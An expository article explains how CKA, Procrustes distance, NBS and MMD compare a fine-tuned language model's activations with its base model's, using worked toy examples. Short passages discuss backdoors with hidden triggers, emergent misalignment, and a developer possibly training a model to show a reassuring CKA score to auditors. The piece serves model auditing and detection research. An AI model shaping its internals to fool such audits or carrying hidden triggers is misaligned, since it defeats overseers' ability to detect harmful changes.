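# Measuring what fine-tuning changed inside a model: similarity scores, optimal transport and two-sample tests

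## What is compared when a fine-tuned model is set beside its base model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset after pretraining, the long first stage that gives the network its general abilities. Developers fine-tune language models to turn them from text predictors into chat assistants, to teach them to refuse dangerous requests, or to improve their mathematics or code. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model is the model after it. A base model may itself have been fine-tuned earlier, as when someone trains a finished chat assistant further and compares the result with that assistant.

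Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. This also changes the intermediate numbers the model computes between a prompt and an answer. Researchers often summarize these internal changes in a single figure, such as a similarity score, a distance or the result of a statistical test. These figures compare different things. Some keep their "no change" value even when every intermediate number is different, and others change even when the model's answers stay the same.

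### From prompts to two matrices

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector begins as an embedding, which depends only on the token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector as a residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to without overwriting it. Because the contributions add up, the output of one component can influence any later component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains.

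An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token for a given input. To compare two models, a researcher runs the same n prompts through both and records one activation per prompt at a chosen layer. The base model's activations form an n × d matrix X, with one row per prompt, where d is the width of the residual stream. The fine-tuned model's activations form a matrix Y of the same shape, and row i of both matrices belongs to the same prompt. A model with 32 layers yields 32 such pairs of matrices. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, uses this set-up throughout.

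A prompt of forty tokens has forty activations at every layer, so using one activation per prompt means selecting or combining them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the activations of the last eight tokens. With 450 prompts and the model Llama-3.1-8B, X is a 450 by 4,096 matrix. Tsatsos also leaves out the formatting that normally surrounds a chat message, so that both models receive exactly the same tokens and none of the difference between X and Y comes from the prompt.

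### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and lets training adjust all of them. For a weight matrix W₀ the result is W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is as large as W₀ itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which now has wide use. LoRA freezes W₀ and restricts the update to a product of two thin matrices:

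W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

The low rank limits how the matrix's output can change. For any input vector x, the output changes by BAx, which always lies in the space of at most eight dimensions spanned by the columns of B. This limit applies only to that matrix. Many matrices have their own adapters, and later layers transform the changed vectors non-linearly, so activations in those layers can differ in many more than eight directions.

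LoRA and full fine-tuning can teach a model equally well but change its weights differently, so equal test scores are weak evidence of equal internal change. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and even at rank 1 in reinforcement learning (training by reward). But *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning after pretraining, found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers bit-for-bit the same as the base model's. Shuttleworth and colleagues first reported in 2024 that LoRA can also give weight matrices new dominant directions nearly unrelated to the old ones, while full fine-tuning produced none. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) takes up both findings.

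### Four points in a plane

Suppose that the residual stream had only two coordinates and the input set only four prompts. In the base model their activations are the corners of a rectangle:

- A at (2, 1) and B at (2, −1), two requests that the model refuses
- C at (−2, 1) and D at (−2, −1), two requests that it answers

One option is to compare the pattern of similarities among the inputs. A is 2 away from B, 4 from C and about 4.5 from D. A full table of such values shows how the model groups its inputs without giving their coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the most common similarity score, makes a table of this kind from X and another from Y, then scores how well they agree from 0 to 1.

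Another thing to compare is the cloud of activations, here four points with no record of which prompt produced each one. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Wasserstein distance compare clouds, so shuffling the rows of Y changes neither.

Another quantity is the paired displacement, which is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's activation on the same input. This gives one vector per prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses these vectors to search for hidden behaviour.

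Four possible effects of fine-tuning on the rectangle separate the three objects.

| Change from X to Y | Distances among inputs | Cloud | Paired displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: every point moves 3 to the right | Same | Moved | (3, 0) for every input |
| Quarter turn about the centre | Same | Wide rectangle becomes a tall one | Length about 3.2 for every input, averaging to zero |
| Exchange: A and D trade places | A is now nearer to C than to B | Same | Length about 4.5 for A and D, zero for B and C, averaging to zero |
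| Mirror: left and right trade places | Same | Same | Length 4 for every input, averaging to zero |

The mirror is the troubling case because it puts A and B exactly where C and D used to be. If the later layers have not changed, the model swaps which requests it answers and which it refuses. Yet CKA is 1, and MMD and the Wasserstein distance are both 0. The individual arrows show the change, but their average does not, because two point left and two point right. A class-conditional distance, computed separately for each kind of input, would also show the change, because the requests the base model refused have moved 4 to the left as a group.

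Paired displacements can be misleading too. If training had also turned every later weight matrix to match the quarter turn, the model's outputs would be exactly as before, but the displacements would still be large. How much this matters depends on whether the two models' axes correspond.

### Why a fine-tuned model is a special case

Subtracting X from Y makes sense only if each coordinate means the same thing in both matrices, which is generally not the case for two networks trained separately. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) calls a direct comparison of their activations ill-defined until both are aligned to one coordinate system.

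In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) measured the mismatch in nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time, to one copy and applied it to the others. At most layers, it rebuilt their activations less accurately than a constant guess would have. For each pair of models, McCann used the Procrustes method to find the single rotation or reflection that best maps one set of activations onto the other. Applying it brought the explained variance back to between 0.85 and 0.99. These rotations were about as large as random ones, with an average distance from "no rotation" of 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation.

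The axes are not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, noted that individual coordinates have a special role in practice, although theory gives them none, and that the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm, is probably the cause. Across 12 language models, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated counterpart in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. That gap appeared in every pair they tested, but it is far too small to justify subtracting one model's activations from another's, so comparisons of unrelated models almost always need a measure that ignores rotation.

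Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model, so before the first training step X equals Y and every axis corresponds to itself. This common start seems to matter more than any weights the models continue to share. McCann trained small models with identical frozen input and output layers but different random initial weights in the layers between, and those inner layers still ended up in widely different rotations.

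How long the correspondence lasts has to be measured. Within a single pretraining run of Pythia-70m, from step 3,000 to step 143,000, McCann found a drift about half as large as the gap between unrelated models. Most fine-tuning is much shorter than that. Tsatsos tested fairly heavy fine-tuning, using base models that DeepSeek had trained further on 800,000 samples written with the help of a stronger reasoning model. In a preliminary run, the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompt had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. For checkpoints fine-tuned only with reinforcement learning, the cosines were 0.9998 or above. A few very large coordinates can dominate a raw cosine, so I would not rely on these figures alone.

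Better evidence that fine-tuning leaves a model's axes largely intact comes from tools that still work after it. Tsatsos trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to separate unsafe from safe prompts in four base models, then applied them unchanged to the models' fine-tuned successors, including ordinary chat versions. The probes' AUC (the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one) was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the fine-tuned ones. It would have fallen to about 0.5 if training had scrambled the axes. Not every tool transfers this well. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a base model's autoencoder worked almost perfectly on the chat model for Mistral-7B but poorly for Gemma v1 2B.

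Ignoring rotation is a choice when a fine-tuned model is compared with its base model. Klabunde and colleagues observe that treating rotated activations as equivalent makes no sense where the axes already have fixed meanings, and a fine-tuned model is close to this case because it starts from the base model. Studies of fine-tuning have still used measures that ignore rotation. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared fine-tuned language encoders with their untuned originals and chose CKA partly because rotation does not affect it. In two of their three model families, the early layers stayed similar to the original and the later ones did not, but fine-tuning could have rotated a whole layer's activations without changing these scores.

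### Why small changes matter for safety

Fine-tuning can introduce unwanted behaviour into a model, by accident or by design. Training on a narrow task sometimes changes behaviour well outside that task, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the resulting behaviour is broadly harmful. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tries to predict this misalignment from drift in the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts, which can work only if the change shows in activations on ordinary inputs.

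A backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger) may not show up there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an auditor who has only a base model and its fine-tuned version, and knows neither the trigger nor the training data. Suppose one of the auditor's 1,000 prompts contains the trigger, and its activation moves by 50 units while the others do not move. The average displacement then has a length of 0.05 units. If no prompt contains the trigger, X and Y contain no trace of the triggered behaviour, and the auditor can detect the backdoor only if training had some side effect on other text.

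Comparing activations across all directions can similarly dilute a change that lies along only a few. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning and found that the activations shifted mainly along a small subset of an autoencoder's features. If activations had 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated activations would typically lie about 90 units apart. A shift of 3 units along the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers, could carry a request across the boundary, yet it is about 3% of the typical distance and 0.1% of the squared distance. Real activations vary less evenly across coordinates, and a few coordinates with very large values can make the dilution worse.

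### Detecting, sizing, localizing and interpreting

Model diffing, the study of what changed between two models, covers several tasks that call for different tools. One task is detecting whether anything changed, which anyone who holds both sets of weights can do by checking whether they are identical. It is more useful, but harder, to determine whether the activations differ by more than sampling noise, or by more than a harmless round of fine-tuning would produce. This requires a statistical test and a standard of comparison.

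Interpreting the size of a change requires a scale. In Tsatsos's experiments, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but under the heavier training, directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts. The size of the turn also did not predict how well the old probe worked. Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, so we don't know whether the models' answers changed in step with the angle.

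Localizing a change means finding the layers, inputs or directions that carry it. The residual stream makes the layers harder to identify because whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum, so a difference at layer 20 may have begun at layer 5. Interpreting a change means saying what it does. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) performs several of these tasks in order on one small model. It measures the size of the drift during training, extracts the drift's main directions, and then looks up which of an autoencoder's features those directions disturb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that even a readable feature may not result from the fine-tuning. One remedy it describes is to adapt the autoencoder in stages, changing the data and the model separately, so that a feature that appears with the new data alone is not counted as a change in the model.

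## What does CKA measure, and what does it leave out?

CKA measures how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to deep learning as a way to match up the layers of networks trained from different random starts. Some properties that help with that task are a hindrance when comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model.

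### Building the score

Linear CKA, the usual version, first centres X and Y by subtracting each column's average over the prompts. This removes any shift that all prompts share.

Next, multiply each matrix by its own transpose to get K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These n × n tables are Gram matrices. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of activations i and j, which is positive when the two prompts lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The four-point rectangle from the previous section is already centred, and its Gram matrix is:

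| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| C | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| D | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

Finally, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. Writing this sum as ⟨K, L⟩, the score is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is read as one long vector. Swapping A and D changes the entry for A and B from 3 to −3 and the entry for A and C from −3 to 3. Multiplying the old and new tables entry by entry and adding the products gives 128. Doing the same with either table and itself gives 272, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47. The shift, the quarter turn and the mirror do not change the table, so CKA is 1 for each of them.

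The sum ⟨K, L⟩ also equals ‖YᵀX‖², where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. A researcher with 100,000 prompts can therefore compute it from a d × d matrix without building the n × n tables.

Dividing the same sum by (n − 1)² gives the standard estimate of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 for testing whether two variables are independent. CKA is HSIC normalized so that scaling the activations doesn't change it. Kornblith and colleagues note that HSIC is an MMD, the distance between the true pairs of activations and pairs matched at random. So a CKA reliably above chance shows that the two models' activations are related. That is hardly ever in doubt for a fine-tuned model and its base, and the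 interesting differences are all between CKA values close to 1.

### Changes that leave CKA at 1

CKA stays at 1 if fine-tuning shifts all prompts' representations by the same amount, rotates or reflects them, or rescales them uniformly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) states formally that linear CKA depends only on the distances among the inputs, up to a common factor. If fine-tuning pushed every prompt 3 units along the refusal direction, the model might refuse a very different set of requests, but CKA would still be 1.

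Raghu and colleagues argued that a similarity score should also ignore any invertible linear change, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others, because the next layer's weights can undo it. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs up the most correlated directions in two sets of activations and gives each pair equal weight, however little variance it carries. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same value to all full-rank sets of activations when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs. This applies to Tsatsos's setup, where 4,096 coordinates far outnumber 450 prompts. Kornblith and colleagues add that stretching matters to training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance. Rotating the inputs does not change the course of gradient descent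 in the linear case.

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, where the earlier indexes they tried had failed. That task requires a score that ignores rotation. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base doesn't require one, but CKA can still be useful there alongside a measure that responds to rotation. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) tracked an image classifier through a series of tasks, with examples from old tasks mixed into the training. The activations for the first task's images drifted, but the relations among those images, as measured by CKA, changed only slowly. Large displacements together with a high CKA suggest that the inputs' activations moved together, and the next thing to check is whether the later layers changed to match.

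### Procrustes distance and NBS

The Procrustes distance is the distance between X and Y after rotating or reflecting Y to bring it as close as possible to X. It equals the smallest value of ‖X − YR‖ over all rotations and reflections R. In the exchange of A and D, the squared displacements add up to 40. The best R reduces this sum to 8, so the Procrustes distance is √8, or about 2.8.

Its relation to CKA is easiest to see through the matrix XᵀY. With a suitable rotation of each model's axes, XᵀY becomes diagonal, and the numbers on the diagonal are its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. Each one says how strongly one rotated axis of X varies together with its partner in Y. In these terms:

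- CKA = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)
- Procrustes distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)
- NBS = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) turns the quantity inside the Procrustes distance into a score from 0 to 1. It is unaffected by the same shifts, rotations and rescalings as CKA, but it sums the singular values, while CKA sums their squares. In the exchange, both singular values are 8, so NBS is 16/20, or 0.8, while CKA is 0.47. The two scores are not interchangeable, and either can be lower.

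Many papers report an "angular Procrustes" score, which is the angle whose cosine is NBS, often rescaled so that 1 means identical. Unlike plain CKA, the angle obeys the triangle inequality, as a distance should, so the direct route between two models is never longer than a detour through a third.

### Why small components barely count

The squares matter because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and the eigenvalue λ of a component is proportional to that variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA as

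CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ is the vector of the prompts' positions along the i-th component of X, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is that component's eigenvalue. The vector vⱼ and eigenvalue μⱼ are defined the same way for Y.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to work out what happens when one component loses all its information. Let Y be a copy of X in which random noise of equal variance replaces the prompts' positions along component k.

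1. The eigenvalues are the same in both models, so the denominator is Σλᵢ².
2. Every component other than k matches itself perfectly and is perpendicular to the rest, so it adds λᵢ² to the numerator.
3. With many prompts, random noise is nearly perpendicular to every component of X, so component k adds almost nothing.

This leaves CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ². For NBS, the remaining singular values of XᵀY are the λᵢ themselves, so NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ. When Cloos and colleagues perturbed real data one component at a time, both scores closely followed these formulas.

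Suppose that a layer has just three components, with eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1:

| Component replaced by noise | Share of variance | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Second | 9.0% | 0.990 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Third | 0.9% | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.91 |

Scrambling the second component destroys everything the model encoded there but lowers CKA by only 0.01. In a layer with thousands of components, if the largest carries half the variance, replacing one that carries 1% lowers CKA by at most 0.0004. A safety-relevant direction could well carry that little variance. CKA and NBS fall by the same amount when all components have equal variance, so the gap between them depends on how unevenly variance is spread across the components.

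The last column of the table makes angular Procrustes look slightly better than it is. The angle is a fixed function of NBS, so it spreads out scores near 1 without adding any information. Comparing a score with the scores of harmless fine-tunes gives the same ranking with either measure. Replacing squares with plain sums, by contrast, changes which of two altered models ranks as closer to the base.

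### High scores despite lost information

Cloos and colleagues tested what a high score guarantees by creating artificial data that scored highly against five sets of brain recordings. The recordings came from monkeys that were judging moving dots, reaching for targets or looking at pictures. For each set, the researchers started with random numbers of the same shape and gradually adjusted them until their similarity to the recording was close to 1. Along the way, they tested whether a simple classifier could read the task variables, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion, from the artificial data.

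A CKA close to 1 did not guarantee that the artificial data encoded the task variables as well as the neural recording did. This was clearest for a recording from the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements, where data optimised for CKA never matched the recording in encoding the colour-or-motion variable. Optimisation reproduced the recording's components in order of variance, and under CKA the low-variance components appeared only when the score was already very high. They appeared much earlier when the data was optimised for angular Procrustes.

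They also found no single score that means "similar enough" for every recording. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the task variable in one recording, while another needed more than 0.8. For the frontal eye field recording, they searched for artificial data with every combination of CKA and angular Procrustes scores. Data with high Procrustes similarity always had high CKA, but some data with high CKA did not have high Procrustes similarity. They ran this search on only one recording, though theory also supports the result.

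Ordinary fine-tuning does not try to maximise CKA. The experiments with optimised noise therefore show what differences can exist despite a high score, but give little evidence of how often training produces them. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a more realistic test on BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, smallest first, and tracked how well a linear probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance it caused exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

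| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that matter most to a layer, looks best here but failed another test. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two models with different random seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than a large change in depth did.

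The 97% figure does not carry over directly to fine-tuning, because two separately trained models differ enormously, which makes the threshold very high. Two harmless fine-tunes of the same base may both score above 0.999, so a fall of 0.0004 might stand out. Whether CKA can detect a small change therefore depends on how much it varies between harmless fine-tunes, as well as on the squares.

Ding and colleagues also tested how well each distance tracked differences in performance across groups of models. Their most relevant group is 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, differing only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. These models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on trick sentences, where a shortcut based on shared words gives the wrong answer. The distances correlated with the gaps in accuracy on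 the trick sentences even though they were computed only from activations on ordinary sentences. The rank correlations were 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

The success did not extend to tests involving antonyms or numbers in which both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied. No measure reached 0.25 on those. Procrustes averaged 0.58 over all the language tests and CKA averaged 0.56, while the two scored the same on image models. Procrustes is therefore the safer default, but only by a small margin.

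### Low scores with the function intact

CKA can also fall sharply when little of consequence has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when Y is a copy of X in which some of the inputs have moved together by a distance c in one direction. If S is the group that stays put and ρ, at most one half, is its share of the inputs, then as c grows CKA approaches

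[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of S‖² / average squared length] × √PR

PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is roughly the number of directions the activations fill. Moving one input's activation has the same effect on CKA as moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier whose activation had typical length before it moved, CKA's limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 activations have not moved.

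The cause is again the squaring, which turns a distant point into one giant component that dominates CKA. An outlier that both models share instead raises CKA. Suppose that one of 1,000 activations is 100 times as long as the others and perpendicular to them. If it is the same in both models, CKA will be about 0.99 or higher even when the other 999 are unrelated. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues that traced very high CKA among the late layers of large image networks to a few dominant inputs of this kind. Language models also have a few very large activation values, so recomputing CKA without the longest activations is worthwhile before interpreting the score.

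Davari and colleagues took an image classifier and shifted its representations of one class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell towards 0, though one linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. A single image had to move much further to have a comparable effect. They then retrained a network to keep its outputs while its table of CKA scores between layers formed pictures such as a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a similar run, the retraining had on its own pushed part of one class far away from everything else.

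They say that these transformations may never arise in many applications, and they do not conclude that CKA is useless. They warn most strongly about models whose training the researcher did not control, such as those downloaded from the internet. Someone auditing a fine-tuned model of unknown origin is in the same position, and a developer could presumably train a model to produce a reassuring CKA score.

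Whether CKA's sensitivity to group shifts is a fault depends on the question. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats this kind of perturbation with an alternative called LFM similarity, which drops at first and then stays at about 0.78 while CKA keeps falling. LFM similarity therefore suits a researcher who only wants to know whether the classes are still separable. An auditor might prefer CKA, because it would fall if fine-tuning moved all harmful requests together, away from everything else. The score would not show which group had moved, however.

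### Too few inputs

CKA also has a statistical bias, which is severe when there are few inputs and many coordinates. The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each activation's product with itself. These entries are always positive, so they add to CKA's numerator for any two models, related or not. In the four-point exchange, they contribute 100 of the numerator's 128. Leaving them out of both matrices lowers the score from 0.47 to 0.16.

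Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have d columns and n rows, it reduces to d/(d + n + 1). For 4,096 coordinates, pure noise scores:

- 0.90 with 450 inputs
- 0.29 with 10,000 inputs
- 0.04 with 100,000 inputs

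Real activations are less evenly spread than random numbers, which lowers this floor. If they behaved as though they were spread evenly over 50 directions, 450 inputs would give a floor of about 0.10. But with a floor of 0.90, the whole range from unrelated to identical would lie between 0.90 and 1, and a CKA of 0.98 would be a fifth of the way from identical to unrelated.

Murphy and colleagues showed the effect on real data by comparing image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA, which drops the diagonal and corrects the centring to match, was about zero for shuffled scans and slightly positive for correctly matched ones. It ranges from −1 to 1, so a small negative value is just noise around zero. There is little reason to use ordinary CKA unless there are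 at least several times as many inputs as coordinates.

Debiasing corrects for having only a sample of inputs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that when the coordinates are also a sample, as when electrodes reach only some of a brain's neurons, the debiased score can be arbitrarily low even if the full systems match perfectly. Anyone with a model's weights can avoid this problem by recording the whole residual stream, but it would return if they kept only a random subset of coordinates to save memory.

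### Kernels and versions

The common alternative to the dot product as a similarity score is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ, usually a fraction of the median distance between inputs, sets how fast it falls. No entry can exceed 1, so a single distant outlier cannot dominate the table as it can in linear CKA.

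In most of their experiments, Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and RBF kernels, and most later work has used the linear one. But RBF results depend on the bandwidth, σ. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that results agreed closely with linear CKA at σ = 0.4 but not at σ = 0.2, and used the smaller value to measure local structure. Davari and colleagues moved two clouds of points apart without changing either one. Linear CKA and RBF CKA with wide bandwidths quickly fell below 0.2, but RBF CKA with σ at 0.2 times the median distance did not change. They doubt that such a narrow kernel captures much of value. An auditor using it would also miss a group of harmful requests whose representations moved away together.

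"CKA" is now a family of measures that differ in which kernel they use, how they estimate HSIC and whether they report an angle. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) counted 12 versions in the code of five papers. The versions gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converts one into another. A CKA of 0.95 in one paper and 0.85 in another may therefore describe the same amount of change.

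### What a high score implies about decodable information

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes the best case for CKA as a measure of function. If we give each prompt a target number, such as 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, we can fit one linear readout that predicts the targets from X and another that predicts them from Y, then take the dot product of their outputs over all prompts. Averaging this dot product over random sets of targets and normalising it gives exactly linear CKA. A high CKA therefore means that, for a typical set of targets, the best linear readouts from the two models give similar outputs.

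The readouts in this result are penalized for large weights. Recovering a signal at full strength from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so under the penalty the readout recovers it at a strength proportional to the direction's eigenvalue. Multiplying two such readouts gives the squared eigenvalue again. A label that lies along a component with 1% of the variance therefore counts 1/2,500 as much as one along a component with 50%.

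Harvey and colleagues also explain why Procrustes similarity constrains CKA and not the reverse. Let P be the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations, D the typical difference between the two readouts, and R the participation ratio of the difference between the two Gram matrices. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

If P is small, D must be small too. The converse holds only if R is also small, which means that the models differ in just a few directions. Procrustes therefore adds the most information when fine-tuning has made many slight changes at once, and the two approaches largely agree when it has made one concentrated change.

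Averaging over targets is a problem for safety work because almost all random targets are meaningless labellings of the prompts, and whether a request is harmful is just one labelling among them. Harvey and colleagues point out that the same calculation works for a single chosen target, so it could measure agreement about harmfulness directly. They also give a formula for the target with the least agreement. With centred activations, the lowest value is zero even for identical models, so the result is informative only if it is negative, which identifies a labelling on which the two readouts make opposing predictions.

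Even the single-target version fits a new readout to each model. In the mirror example, where refused and answered requests swap places, the new readout reverses its sign and the agreement is perfect. The fine-tuned model's own later layers may not have made that adjustment. A readout fitted to the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, as in Tsatsos's probe experiments, would get all four requests wrong.

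## How do MMD and other two-sample tests tell two sets of activations apart?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart X and Y are, treating each as a set of points. A statistical test can then check whether sampling noise alone would explain that distance. Unlike CKA, MMD can detect a shift that all prompts share.

### A distance between averages

The simplest way to compare two clouds is to subtract one average from the other, but this misses changes in spread and shape. MMD instead turns each activation x into a longer list of features, φ(x), and compares the average features. If the features include the square of each coordinate, for example, a change in variance will change their average. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, write the squared distance as

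MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

P and Q are the distributions of the base and fine-tuned models' activations. The mean embeddings μ_P and μ_Q are the averages of φ over P and Q.

The list of features can be infinitely long, but nobody has to write it out. A kernel k(x, y) gives the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y) directly, and expanding the square leaves only such products:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

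E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. MMD is large when activations resemble others from the same model more than they resemble the other model's. With m base activations and n fine-tuned ones, the unbiased estimate is

Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m − 1) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn

The first two sums leave out each activation's comparison with itself. Those terms would inflate the estimate, much as the diagonal of the Gram matrix inflates CKA. Without them, the estimate is right on average but can fall below zero.

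Suppose that activations have a single coordinate, and that the base model produces 0 and 1 while the fine-tuned model produces 2 and 3. The RBF kernel from the previous section, also known as the Gaussian kernel, becomes exp(−(x − y)²/2) when σ is 1:

- Within the base model: k(0, 1) = 0.607
- Within the fine-tuned model: k(2, 3) = 0.607
- Between the models: k(0, 2) = 0.135, k(0, 3) = 0.011, k(1, 2) = 0.607 and k(1, 3) = 0.135, which average 0.222

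The estimate of MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

Gretton and colleagues also give a version for samples of equal size that leaves out the terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ). This version is better when row i of both matrices belongs to the same prompt. A fine-tuned model's activation is usually very close to the base model's on the same prompt, so these terms are unusually large and lower the estimate. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the full formula would give a negative number, while the shorter version would give exactly zero.

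### Which differences a kernel registers

With a linear kernel, k(x, y) is the dot product and φ(x) is x, so MMD is the distance between the two means. The quarter turn in the four-point example leaves the mean unchanged, so the linear kernel gives 0. If the four points are the whole distribution, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 gives an MMD² of 0.18. A polynomial kernel of degree two can detect more kinds of difference than the linear kernel but fewer than the Gaussian. Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are.

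A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance between two points instead of the squared distance. This guarantee applies to the true distributions, so a test on a finite sample may still miss a difference.

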